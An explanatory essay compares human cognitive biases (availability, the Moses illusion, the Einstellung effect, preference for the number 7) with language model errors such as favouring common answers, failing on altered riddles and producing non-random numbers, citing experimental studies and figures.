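The students who had to find twelve examples of assertive behaviour rated themselves as less assertive than those who had to find six, apparently because they struggled to find twelve and inferred that such behaviour was rare. If only the examples mattered, twelve should have raised the ratings more than six did. The result was only marginally significant (p < 0.07), but a second experiment with 158 students found the same pattern with smaller differences.

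In a third experiment, which Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli (1998) describe, people could blame the difficulty of recalling examples on distracting music. They then based their judgment on the number of examples and rated themselves as more assertive after recalling twelve than after six. So the feeling of ease seems to affect people's judgment only when they think it reflects what they are judging.

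This effect has been hard to reproduce. *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (Replication Index, 2021) describes a project that repeated 12 experiments with a large, nationally representative sample. Eleven replicated, but the assertiveness study did not. The evidence for the effect in people is therefore weaker than its place in textbooks suggests.

### How a common answer can beat good clues

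Bayes' rule, which McCoy and colleagues used to predict models' errors, offers a simpler explanation of the preference for common answers. An answer's probability before the model takes account of the question is its *prior*, and the clues in the question have to overcome it. For two possible answers, the rule gives

P(America | clues) / P(Andorra | clues) = [P(America) / P(Andorra)] × [P(clues | America) / P(clues | Andorra)]

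Suppose that the prior is 0.30 for "America" and 0.001 for "Andorra", and that the clues favour Andorra by 50 to 1. The odds are then

(0.30 / 0.001) × (1 / 50) = 300 / 50 = 6

The model still gives America six times the probability of Andorra, which would be about 86% if these were the only two candidates. The clues would have to favour Andorra by more than 300 to 1 to change the answer.

If America really were the right answer 300 times as often as Andorra in questions of this kind, 6 to 1 in its favor would be the correct conclusion. A model can reach the same wrong answer through two different errors. It can use an unsuitable prior. In a quiz that chooses countries evenly, the prior odds are 1 to 1, so the same clues favor Andorra by 50 to 1. It can also give the clues too little weight. "A small state in the Pyrenees between France and Spain" rules America out, so a model that treats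 this as evidence of only 50 to 1 greatly underestimates its strength.

People are better known for the opposite error. In other work, Kahneman and Tversky found that people guess a stranger's occupation from how well the stranger fits the stereotype of that job, and give too little weight to how many people do it.

### Where the "America" example comes from

The example probably comes from *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), which also contains it. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on unfinished statements such as "Obama was born in". The model often gave a common name such as "America" when the right answer was a rare one. They don't report how often this happened.

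They do give figures for a different task, in which GPT-3 sorted texts into 14 equally common categories. It chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". The correlation between how common a category's name was on the web and how often GPT-3 chose it was 0.67, so word frequency accounts for about 45% of the variation in how often it chose each category (0.67² ≈ 0.45).

Zhao and colleagues also measured the prior by asking the question with its content removed. They gave GPT-3 one negative and one positive film review as examples, and then "N/A" in place of a third review. An unbiased model would have given both answers equal probability, but GPT-3 gave "positive" 61.8%. To correct for this, they divided each answer's probability by its probability for the "N/A" input. If a real review scores 60% positive, the corrected values are 0.60 / 0.618 ≈ 0.97 for positive and 0.40 / 0.382 ≈ 1.05 for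 negative, so the answer changes to negative.

The correction can work only if the model's probabilities already reflect the evidence, as they did for film reviews. With one prompt, GPT-3 called far too many reviews positive, but raising the threshold for "positive" from 50% to 68% would have given 94% accuracy. On the unfinished statements, the correction raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy only from 23.5% to 30.1%, so the prior was only part of the problem. When the prompt included four completed statements as examples, accuracy was about 62% with or without the correction.

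Those examples also produced a bias that looks more like human availability. The smallest GPT-3 repeated one of the four example answers in 50.2% of cases, although doing so was correct in only 24.7%. The last answer in the prompt had about twice as many excess repetitions as the first. Schwarz and colleagues mention a comparable experiment from 1984, in which people saw words containing the letter T too briefly to notice them and then gave higher estimates of how common such words were. Recent exposure affected responses in both cases. But the people were estimating a frequency, while GPT-3 was completing a fact and may have treated the examples as evidence that answers in this list tended to recur.

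### When the right answer is an unlikely piece of text

GPT-4 had more trouble counting to 29 than to 30, and it shows a similar pattern with whole sentences. McCoy and colleagues tested it on shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Decoding such a message doesn't require judging what its author was likely to write. Yet GPT-4 was right 51% of the time when the message was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. When it had to reverse the order of a list of words, its accuracy was 97% if the result was a probable sentence and 53% if it was not.

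In one of the failures, GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" when the correct decoding was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning". The wrong answer begins with the same letter and is fluent English. A system that decodes individual letters unreliably but strongly favors ordinary English would make this kind of mistake.

The rarity of a task also affects accuracy. This cipher shifted letters by 12 places, which is much rarer online than a shift of 13. Similarly, GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. The probability of the input affected accuracy less than the probability of the output did. GPT-4 encoded probable sentences correctly 21% of the time and improbable ones 11% of the time.

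In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated several of the tests with a preview version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which can work through a message letter by letter. It did much better overall, but its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. It also tended to write more tokens of reasoning when the answer was improbable.

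The amount of reasoning a model uses can show that one task is harder than another even when its accuracy is nearly the same on both. o1 was right every time when it formed acronyms from the first letter of each word, and 99.9% of the time when it used the second letter, a much rarer task, but the second task took far more tokens. Sorting words into reverse alphabetical order looked as easy as normal sorting, but when every word on the list began with "i", o1 did substantially worse on the reversed version.

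McCoy and colleagues give two possible reasons why the effect persists. The reasoning is itself generated text, so probable sequences have an advantage at every step. The model may also favour a line of reasoning because it leads to a plausible-looking answer. They suggest that running a program for such tasks could avoid the problem, because a program that shifts letters works the same way whether or not the result is good English.

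Reasoning models have improved a great deal since 2024, so o1's percentages are a poor guide to how current models perform. But a perfect score from a newer model wouldn't show that the effect had gone. Given the acronym result, it would also be worth comparing how much reasoning the model needs for probable and improbable answers.

### Frequent facts and memorised capitals

Testing the effect of frequency directly requires access to the training text. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used OLMo-7B, an open model whose training text researchers can search. For 1,197 facts in 12 languages, they counted the documents that contained both halves of the fact, such as "France" and "Paris". The logarithm of this count had a correlation of 0.93 with the probability that the model recalled the fact. On a logarithmic scale, an increase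 from 10 documents to 100 is the same size as an increase from 100 to 1,000.

Despite this strong correlation, frequency alone doesn't determine whether a model recalls a given fact. Liu and colleagues also looked for the best frequency cut-off in each language, predicting recall for every fact above it and failure for every fact below it. In English, with a cut-off of 108 documents, these predictions were correct for 82% of the facts. Across the languages, accuracy ranged from 60% for Spanish to 84% for Greek.

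Many of the exceptions were facts that the model recalled even though they were rare in the language of the question. In Catalan, it recalled 384 facts below the cut-off. Liu and colleagues attribute such cases mainly to transfer from English, where the same facts were common. But this transfer was limited, whereas bilingual people can usually recall in one language what they learned in the other.

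Language models and people both recall frequent facts better than rare ones. Tversky and Kahneman started from this observation about human memory, but the availability heuristic they built on it is the inference that something is frequent because it is easy to recall. OLMo's results can be explained without assuming that the model makes this inference.

A model can also answer with a fact it learned well in training instead of what the prompt states. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave models prompts that stated a false capital, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for the capital. They paired every country with the other countries' capitals, which made 62,992 prompts, and tested GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The models gave the real capital more often for countries that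 appeared more often in the training text, and larger models gave it more often than smaller ones.

The models accepted a rare false capital, such as "Palikir" (the capital of Micronesia), more readily than a common one, such as "Beijing". A simple preference for common words would have had the opposite effect. Perhaps a famous capital is so strongly linked to its own country that it fits any other poorly. Whatever the reason, a word's frequency isn't enough to predict what a model will say, because what else the model has learned about the word also matters.

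In a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, Yu and colleagues then found a single attention head (one of many units that carry out attention in parallel) that promoted the memorised capital. When they multiplied its output by a negative number, the model gave the capital stated in the prompt 88% of the time and the memorised one 4% of the time. Strengthening the memorised answer was harder, and the method didn't always work for other kinds of facts. Still, the experiment shows that the competing answers from memory and the prompt can depend on partly separate components.

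It is debatable whether "Warsaw" is an error here. The prompt contained no instruction to accept the false statement, and many people would also answer "Warsaw". A familiar riddle with one detail changed creates the same conflict but has a clear right answer, which must come from the new wording.

### Opposite departures from frequency

The recording of famous names shows how the human and model errors differ. The less famous names were slightly more frequent, so anyone who had gone by frequency would have answered correctly. People went wrong because they relied on how easily they recalled the names, and fame made some easier to recall. A model that answers "America" instead of "Andorra" has given too much weight to frequency, letting the fact that "America" is the more common word outweigh the clues in the question.

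The two errors therefore need different remedies. Accurate counts would correct the judgement about the names. A model needs either a prior that suits the question, which Zhao and colleagues' correction provides, or better use of the clues. Giving it counts of how often each country appears in text would not help.

Tversky and Kahneman's definition leaves some room for a comparison, because it covers how easily people make associations as well as how easily they recall examples. In one of their experiments, people heard a list of word pairs, some naturally related, such as "knife" and "fork", and others unrelated, such as "head" and "fork". They judged the related pairs to have occurred more often, although both kinds were equally frequent. Associations formed over long experience had distorted their judgement of a list they had just heard. The error is similar when a model answers with a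 memorised capital instead of the one in the prompt, because an old association again interferes with the use of recent information.

This is a better case for a resemblance than "America" is, but only for the direction of the effect. In the experiment with word pairs, people still judged pairs that had occurred three times to be more frequent than pairs that had occurred twice, so the association added to the evidence without replacing it. Yu and colleagues counted which of two answers won, which can't show whether the losing answer still had some influence. An attention head in Pythia also isn't evidence of how people store associations.

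### Testing models for an effect of ease

For a closer match, a model would have to treat difficulty in producing examples as evidence that they are rare. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites the assertiveness study as a basis for one of its four families of bias, but its test for that family asks a model to compare two items and then swaps their order. The order affected the choice in 30% of cases for GPT-4o-mini, 56% for Llama-3.3-70B and 66% for Qwen2.5-72B. These order effects are large, but the test does not measure ease of recall.

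Huang and colleagues also compared the internal activity of models under two kinds of instruction. One said that vivid or recent events are easier to recall and often feel more frequent than they are. The other added that this ease is not a reliable sign of frequency. Across all four model families, a simple classifier identified the kind of instruction from this activity with an average accuracy of 97.8%. This shows that the models represent the difference between two pieces of advice about a bias, which a model could do without having the bias.

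A better test would adapt the design of Schwarz and colleagues. A model could list either six or twelve examples of something and then estimate how common it is. The examples stay in its context, so twelve should support a higher estimate than six. A lower estimate after twelve would be a reason to suspect that the difficulty of producing examples affected the estimate, particularly if the effect disappeared when the prompt included an irrelevant explanation for the difficulty, as it did when people could attribute the difficulty to music. The test would need a new topic, because the assertiveness study is famous enough that models' training data probably includes descriptions of it.

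It is less clear what would count as ease of recall in a model. Low next-token probabilities might be a sign of difficulty, and so might long reasoning. McCoy and colleagues measured difficulty by the extra tokens that o1 generated for improbable answers, but they didn't test whether o1 itself drew any conclusion from the length of its reasoning. When a model lists many examples, the later ones may also be weaker, and it could lower its estimate because of their content rather than the difficulty of producing them. Schwarz and colleagues had to rule out the same explanation for people.

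### Could models inherit the news media's view of danger?

Text doesn't mention events in proportion to how often they happen. In 1978, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked Americans to estimate the yearly deaths from 41 causes and compared the estimates with newspaper coverage. Homicide killed 23% fewer people than suicide, but a newspaper reported it 9.6 times as often and gave it 15 times as much space. The researchers concluded that people overestimate dramatic causes of death and suggested that the media were partly responsible. Textbooks often use this finding as an example of the availability heuristic.

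Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalysed these data together with two later studies, from Germany and Switzerland. All three datasets gave very strong evidence that the media overrepresent dramatic deaths. Only the original data showed a reliable bias of this kind in people's estimates, and the three datasets combined gave evidence against such a bias. Further analyses suggest that people rely more on deaths in their own social circle than on what they see in the news.

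A model has no social circle, so it could be more exposed to the distortion than people are. If it estimated deaths from how often its training text mentions each cause, it would greatly overestimate deaths from homicide. But that text also contains official death statistics, and a model that recalls them doesn't need to rely on the number of mentions. The 1978 study and many warnings about exaggerated fears are in the text too. It is not known which of these influences is strongest.

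Pachur's measure would suit a test on models. It gives each cause a relative rank,

(r − 1) / (N − 1)

where r is its place among N causes, counted from the rarest. Suppose that a cause is 21st of 41 in actual deaths and 33rd in media coverage. Its relative ranks are 20/40 = 0.5 and 32/40 = 0.8, so the media overrepresent it by 0.3. A model's estimates would give a third rank, and the question is whether that rank is closer to 0.5 or to 0.8. With an open model such as OLMo, researchers could replace newspaper coverage with the number of mentions in the training text itself. Recent figures from countries that the published studies don't cover would make it harder for the model to repeat known results. If models did turn out to overestimate dramatic deaths, the error would look human mainly by comparison with the people of the 1978 study, since the German and Swiss participants didn't reliably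 make it.

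## What happens when a famous puzzle is altered?

When someone changes a detail in a famous puzzle, a model may still give the old answer. People make this kind of mistake too, and psychologists have studied it since the 1940s.

### The wrong name in a familiar question

In 1981 Erickson and Mattson warned people that some questions might be unanswerable, then asked them, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" People usually answer "two", although in the Bible Noah takes the animals. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reports that people who knew the right facts still gave the usual answer to 52.3% of such questions. The figure was 26.5% when people instead judged a statement beginning with "Moses" as true or false.

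The illusion depends on the wrong name being plausible. Moses, like Noah, is a figure from the Bible, and the illusion disappeared when the question named Nixon instead. Büttner (2002), in *Moses and the Ark*, lists a related experiment from 1993 that asked where to bury the survivors of an accident. Depending on the wording, 26% to 46% of people noticed that survivors aren't buried when the accident was a plane crash, compared with 73% to 93% when it was a bicycle crash.

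One explanation is that people check only part of a question against memory and accept a good enough match. Alternatively, they might notice the mistake and answer what the questioner must have meant, or not care enough to read closely. Speckmann and Unkelbach tested both alternatives. They gave 98 students 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them with a wrong detail, and always offered "can't say" as an option. The students still gave the usual answer to 49% of the faulty questions. In later experiments, paying people for correct answers reduced the illusion only slightly.

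### A practised method that hides an easier one

The psychologist Abraham Luchins showed in 1942 that a practised method can also keep people from noticing an easier one. Merim Bilalić and Peter McLeod describe the experiment in their Scientific American article *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One*. Volunteers had to measure out 100 units of water with jugs that held 21, 127 and 3 units. The solution is 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100, and the same steps solved the next few problems. Then they had to measure 20 units with jugs that held 23, 49 and 3. The old method still works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but 23 − 3 = 20 is much easier.

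Many people missed the easier method. Shulman's *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving* (1951) reports that college freshmen in one of Luchins's studies used the long method in 77% of their answers to the first two such problems. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set. A warning helped somewhat. Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022) reports that more than half of the participants found the short method after Luchins told them, "Don't be blind."

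In *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, Crooks and McNeil (2009) repeated the experiment with 81 students and varied the amount of practice. They left out students who had already heard of the puzzle.

| Practice problems | Used the short method on both of the first two test problems | Solved a problem that only the short method solves |
|---|---|---|
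| 0 | 76% | 95% |
| 1 | 22% | 89% |
| 5 | 27% | 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 12% | 75% |
| 40 | 7% | 43% |

The long method solved the first two problems, though inefficiently. The problem that only the short method solves is a better counterpart to an altered riddle, because the familiar approach fails on it. Most students solved it unless they had practised the long method many times. Each group had only about 13 students, so the individual percentages are rough.

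Chess players show a similar pattern. Bilalić and McLeod found that experts who saw a familiar five-move checkmate missed a three-move one on the same board. The players said they were looking for a shorter solution, but a camera showed that they kept looking at the squares involved in the familiar one. When the familiar sequence was an obvious blunder in a 2013 study by Heather Sheridan and Eyal Reingold, all 17 experts and most of the 17 novices found the alternative, which suggests that people are most likely to miss an alternative when the familiar answer still works.

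### Riddles with the trick removed

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, gave altered riddles to both models and people. They took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In their main example, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays for three days and leaves on Friday. This is possible because Friday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which needs no trick, since Monday is three days after Friday. (The pair they actually tested has the cowboy arrive on Sunday and stay one night.)

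Nine models answered all 60 items ten times each, for 5,400 responses. Each response had to give one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. Another model marked the responses, and its marks closely matched those of a person who checked 240 of them. One hundred adults at Princeton University each answered three real riddles and three altered ones on paper, with no time limit.

| | Correct on real riddles | Correct on altered riddles |
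|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Average of the nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |

Across both kinds of riddle, models were right 67.9% of the time and people 65.8%, so an overall score would have hidden the difference. In 90.8% of their errors on altered riddles, the models answered as if there were a trick when there wasn't. People's errors on real riddles were less uniform, and 57.6% came from taking the riddle literally.

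Gemini 3.1 Pro looked for a trick in only about 3% of its responses to altered riddles, while the other eight models did so in 34.6% to 57.4% of theirs. Fascendini and colleagues do not explain why Gemini did better, but its result shows that the error isn't inevitable in a language model.

They conclude that the format of a riddle leads models to look for a trick, whatever the content. Their figures suggest something weaker. Models gave trick answers to 82.7% of real riddles and 49.7% of altered ones, so the content made a considerable difference, though not a large enough one.

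### Do models recall the old answer?

A model could get an altered riddle wrong in two ways. It could recall the answer to the original, or it could fail to recognise the riddle but expect a trick because the question sounds like a riddle. Most questions that sound like riddles do have a trick, so expecting one is reasonable, but a strong prior can outweigh the evidence in the question.

Fascendini and colleagues tested whether the models recalled the real riddles by giving each model the first 40% of each riddle's words and asking it to continue word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 13 of the 30 riddles almost exactly, while Qwen3.5 reproduced only one. All nine models could complete a well-known riddle about an echo, but there were others that no model could complete.

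The better a model could reproduce a riddle, the better it did on the original and the worse it did on the altered version. An increase of one standard deviation in reproduction accuracy multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.43 for the original and by 0.76 for the altered version. A 50% chance of being right would become about 59% on the original and 43% on the altered version.

This is good evidence that recall causes some of the errors, although it is only a correlation. A famous riddle may also sound more like a riddle than an obscure one, which would make a model more likely to treat it as a trick question. Newly written riddles in the same style would separate the two explanations, because a model could still treat them as trick questions but could not have memorized their answers.

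A model that has memorised a riddle also doesn't necessarily repeat the old answer when the riddle is altered. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had memorised the same number of riddles by this measure, but one answered 86.0% of the altered versions correctly and the other 34.6%. The difference must come partly from how the models use what they have memorised.

Some other collections of altered puzzles are less useful for estimating how often models fail. People building a set for *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) were told to edit a famous puzzle until its solution was trivial, then check that large models still gave the old answer. If the models got it right, the person had to try another edit. Such a set shows that these errors exist, but its failure rate would be high by design. Fascendini and colleagues do not describe selecting puzzles this way.

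### Who should the models compete against?

Few people in the riddle study already knew the riddles. Fascendini and colleagues discarded the responses of anyone who knew the riddle in question, which removed only eight of the 600. The remaining participants had to solve the original riddles from scratch, while the models could often reproduce memorized answers. When people read the altered versions, they had no memorized answer to mislead them.

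The opposite results may therefore reflect a difference in knowledge more than a difference in reasoning. For a fairer comparison, researchers could teach people the 30 original riddles until they could recite them, wait a few days, and then mix the altered versions into a longer quiz. A second group would take the same quiz without having learned the riddles. If the trained group did much worse than the second group on the altered versions, people would be making the same mistake as the models.

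The Moses illusion is the closest existing substitute for this experiment. People who know the story of the ark miss the changed name about half the time, and the models failed about half of the altered riddles. The similar percentages mean little because the questions are so different. However, the models' errors lean in the same direction as those of people who know the original, but not those of people who don't.

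The evidence on what makes these errors more or less likely is incomplete. Greater familiarity made the models more likely to fail, and more practice with the water jugs did the same to students. But Speckmann and Unkelbach cite a 2017 study in which expertise made people less prone to the Moses illusion. These human results don't contradict each other, because knowing a subject well is different from having repeated one solution many times. But they make it hard to predict how people who had memorised the riddles would behave.

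People often overlook the mistake when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, but they notice it when the name is Nixon. Researchers could easily run a similar test on models by changing a detail of a riddle slightly in one version and absurdly in another. If a model still gave the original riddle's answer to the absurd version, it would be missing the kind of change that people notice.

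Scoring is also difficult because some altered riddles have more than one good answer. If the cowboy's horse is called Sunday, he can still ride out on a Monday, so the old answer also explains the new story. Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept only one answer per riddle, but they began accepting alternatives when they saw such cases. This raised people's score on the real riddles from 36.7% to 50.5%, and the main result held under both methods. The line between trick and literal riddles is also blurred, since the answer key lists the standard answers to five of the 30 real riddles as literal. In one of these, the solver has to name something that looks and acts like a cat but isn't one, and the answer is a kitten.

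### The Monty Hall problem with a golden sheep

Altered probability puzzles avoid this difficulty because their correct answers can be calculated. In the original Monty Hall problem, a car is behind one of three doors, and a contestant chooses a door. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with no car behind it and offers the contestant the chance to switch. Switching wins the car with probability 2/3.

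Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, changed the Monty Hall problem so that the contestant should stay rather than switch. The doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a "golden" sheep, which the contestant wants because its billionaire owner would pay a great deal to get it back. The host, who can't tell the two sheep apart, opens another door that hides a sheep, choosing at random if both do, and reveals the ordinary one.

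| Behind the chosen door | Chance that the host then shows the ordinary sheep | Probability of both |
|---|---|---|
| Golden sheep | 1 | 1/3 |
| Car | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Ordinary sheep | 0 | 0 |

Given that the host has shown the ordinary sheep, the probability that the golden one is behind the chosen door is

(1/3) / (1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3

The contestant should therefore stay. Several models recommended switching, which is the right answer to the original puzzle. Avena and colleagues don't say how many models made this mistake or whether they were using extended reasoning. They also didn't test people. Someone who had learned "always switch" as a rule might easily make the same mistake, and this puzzle takes more work than counting three days from Friday.

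They also disguised other classic problems while keeping the underlying mathematics the same. The models were nearly perfect on most of the familiar versions, but their performance fell by more than 20% on average when the story changed. In these cases the models failed to apply a solution they knew, whereas on the golden sheep puzzle they applied a known solution where it didn't belong. Some of the stronger models recognised the original problem through the disguise, so the models may have relied on having seen the problems before even more than the drop indicates.

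### Does reasoning help?

Fascendini and colleagues report that no model in the riddle study used extended reasoning. They switched it off for Qwen3.5 because its responses took too long. The models had only a one-sentence explanation to write, which gave them little opportunity to detect that the trick was missing.

Avena and colleagues tested eight pairs of models, one with reasoning and one without in each pair, on 20 counterintuitive probability problems. Average accuracy was 59%, and the best result was 84%, from GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Reasoning helped in every pair except Mistral Large 3. The models that did worst on the disguised problems also lacked reasoning. Reasoning would therefore probably have improved the scores on altered riddles, though these results can't show by how much. Companies have released newer models since both studies, and given the large gap between Gemini 3.1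 Pro and the rest, the average may no longer apply.

Time to think helps people as well. Shulman describes experiments by Luchins and by Milton Rokeach in which people under time pressure stuck more to the long method for the jug problems. The two remedies are similar, but further checking reduces so many kinds of error that the similarity is weak evidence of a common cause.

### Illusions that are not there

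A similar error occurs with pictures. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. Fascendini and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Tomer Ullman showed models a similar picture with lines that differed in length. The models still reported an optical illusion, an error Ullman called the "illusion-illusion".

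People who look at the original Müller-Lyer picture see a difference in length that doesn't exist, even if they have never heard of the illusion. Models can make the opposite mistake with the altered picture and say that lines of different lengths are equal, probably because the picture resembles others that their training data labelled as illusions. A closer human counterpart would be a psychology student who glances at the altered picture, recognises the textbook example and says that the lines are equal. Briefly showing the altered picture to students who know the illusion, and to people who don't, would test whether familiarity misleads people in the same way.

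## What do people and models pick when no answer is better than another?

When a model is unsure, a common answer can be a good guess. This reason for favouring common answers doesn't apply when someone asks for a random number from 1 to 10, because 7 is no better than 4. The only requirement is that every number has the same chance. Researchers can't tell from a single answer whether this requirement is met, so they have to look at the pattern across many answers.

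### Why so many people say 7

In *The predominance of seven and the apparent spontaneity of numerical choices*, Kubovy and Psotka (1976) asked 558 passers-by for the first number that came to mind between 0 and 9. Across this survey and three earlier studies, 28.4% of 1,770 people chose 7, almost three times the 10% expected if all ten digits were equally popular. Kubovy and Psotka then changed the request for other groups, in experiments described by the writer Ian Leslie.

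| Request | Answer | Share who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| A number from 0 to 9 | 7 | 28.4% |
| A number from 0 to 9, "like 7" | 7 | about 17% |
| A number from 6 to 15 | 7 | about 17% |
| A number from 20 to 29 | 27 | 27.7% |
| A number from 70 to 79 | 77 | 15.5% |

The number 7 did not stay popular in the range from 6 to 15, which counts against the idea that people pick it because they think it lucky. Hearing "like 7" made 7 less popular, which counts against the idea that people give the number that comes to mind most easily. Kubovy and Psotka concluded that people try to give an answer that looks spontaneous, which 7 no longer does once someone has mentioned it. They conjectured that 7 usually wins because there is something against every other digit: 0 and 1 are endpoints, 5 is the traditional midpoint, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are even, and 3, 6 and 9 are multiples of 3.

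This explanation isn't settled. *A short note on number preference* argues that it is compatible with a cultural one. The numbers people pick also depend on the task. Baird and Noma (1975), in *Psychophysical study of numbers*, asked people for numbers they thought others would produce, and round numbers dominated. But Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, cites an informal online survey of 200,000 people in which multiples of 10 were the least popular choices from 1 to 100. When people want to appear random, they may avoid round numbers because these are so common elsewhere.

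### Tuned models settle on very few numbers

Most studies of models repeat the same request many times and count the answers. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) instead calculated the probability of every possible answer for 18 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. The prompt asked for a random integer from 1 to N.

Suppose that a model writes numbers digit by digit and gives "1" a probability of 0.30 as the first token. This is not yet the probability of the answer 1, because the model could continue and write 17. If it stops after "1" a tenth of the time, the answer 1 has a probability of 0.30 × 0.1 = 0.03. In general,

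P(n) = P(the tokens of n) × P(stopping after n)

Ansari rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1 over the valid answers, then measured how far they were from equal. The measure is the total variation distance:

TV = ½ Σ |P(n) − 1/N|

This distance is the share of probability that would have to move to make all the numbers equally likely. A model that always answers 17 when N is 30 has 29/30 too much probability on 17 and 1/30 too little on each of the other 29 numbers. Its distance is ½ × (29/30 + 29/30) = 1 − 1/30 ≈ 0.967, the maximum for this range. Google's gemma-3-4b scored 0.135 after pretraining alone and 0.966 after instruction tuning, when it almost always answered 17.

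All 15 models that gave usable answers both before and after tuning moved further from equal probabilities, by between 0.115 and 0.831. The next table shows which numbers became more or less likely when the range was 1 to 100. The figures are medians across models, and 1 means no preference.

| Comparison | Human account | Pretraining only | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number 1 against an average number between the ends | Avoided | 0.36 | 0.00 |
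| The number 100 against an average number between the ends | Avoided | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| Odd numbers against even ones | Preferred | 1.16 | 2.09 |
| Multiples of 10 against their equal share | No prediction | 0.92 | 0.00 |

The models match Kubovy and Psotka's account best at the ends of the range. Their preference for odd numbers is less reliable. When the range stopped at 20 or 30, tuned models favoured even numbers in about a third of the tests. The models hardly avoid the midpoint at all. When the range was 1 to 5, tuned models picked the midpoint, 3, most often in 30 of 33 tests.

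Ansari says the avoidance of round numbers has no counterpart in this human research. The online survey suggests that people avoid them too, although it is much weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. If models had learned this habit from ordinary human writing, it should have been present after pretraining, and it wasn't. The tuning data may have contained human habits of number choice, but Ansari could not test this. The pretrained versions did avoid endpoints, but the two example answers in their prompt may have contributed to this, since neither was at the end of its range.

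People's and models' favourite numbers match only in the smallest comparable range. From 1 to 10, tuned models favoured 7 in 28 of 33 tests, and pretrained versions already did so in 11 of 16. Models agreed less in larger ranges. The most common favourites were 14 in ranges up to 20, 17 in ranges up to 30 and 42 in ranges up to 100, each in fewer than half of the tests. Both 14 and 42 are even, and 42 is a multiple of 3, so neither fits the conjecture about why people choose 7. Coronado-Blázquez attributes the popularity of 42 to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, where it is the answer to the meaning of life. Tuning didn't give the models a shared favourite either, as it raised the probability of 17 in ten models and lowered it in five.

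### Do models exaggerate the human preference?

Coronado-Blázquez asked six models for random numbers in seven languages, 75,600 times in total. When asked for a number from 1 to 10, Gemini 2.0, GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 each chose 7 about 80% of the time. But DeepSeek-R1 favoured 5 in Chinese, and Llama 3.1 favoured 8 in Chinese and Russian. Language also affected the strength of the preference. At the highest temperature setting, which gives unlikely tokens a better chance, Gemini 2.0 still chose 7 every time in English but only 34% of the time in Japanese.

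The overall frequency of numbers in text can't explain these choices. Numbers beginning with 1 are the most common in many kinds of data, yet the models almost never answered 1. They seem to have learned which numbers tend to follow a request for a random one. Written reasoning helped little. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning included dice, the digits of pi and invented phone numbers, and sometimes went through about 40 candidates, but its answers were still far from random.

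Leslie concludes that models amplify a human bias, because only 28% of people choose 7 while models do so about 90% of the time. This comparison is imperfect, because the 28% comes from many people who each answered once, while the 90% comes from one model answering repeatedly. A person whose lucky number is 7 might also choose it every time. Comparing many people with many models would be fairer. The agreement on 7 in 28 of 33 tests suggests that models' answers would still vary less than people's, but several of those models came from the same developers, and many took part in two tests.

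In longer random sequences, GPT-3.5 shared one human bias but not another. Harrison (2024), in *A Comparison of Large Language Model and Human Performance*, had the model produce 10,000 sequences of random digits. In a truly random sequence, a digit repeats the previous one 10% of the time. People in an earlier study repeated digits 7.6% of the time and GPT-3.5 only 0.1%, so the model avoided repeats even more than people did. But people counted up by one, as in 4 to 5, more often than expected by chance (15.4% instead of 9%), while GPT-3.5 did so less often (6.3%).

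These results also don't show whether models choose 7 for the same reason people do. A simple test would be to add "like 7" to the prompt. People choose 7 less often after this hint, so a model that chose it more often would be reacting in the opposite way.

### The first solution that works

Arbitrary choices also arise in problems with several correct answers. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal each need a different room from rooms 1, 2 and 3, and Ben can't have room 3. Four arrangements work equally well. In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) gave six open models larger puzzles of this kind, with two to six solutions, and analysed 32 answers to each puzzle.

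Every model had a default solution, one it gave more often than chance would explain. On puzzles with six solutions, if the choices were random, the most frequent solution would make up about 26% of answers by luck. The models' most frequent solution exceeded this by 28 to 47 percentage points. Depending on the pair, two models shared a default on 63% to 91% of the 72 main puzzles, compared with about 30% by chance.

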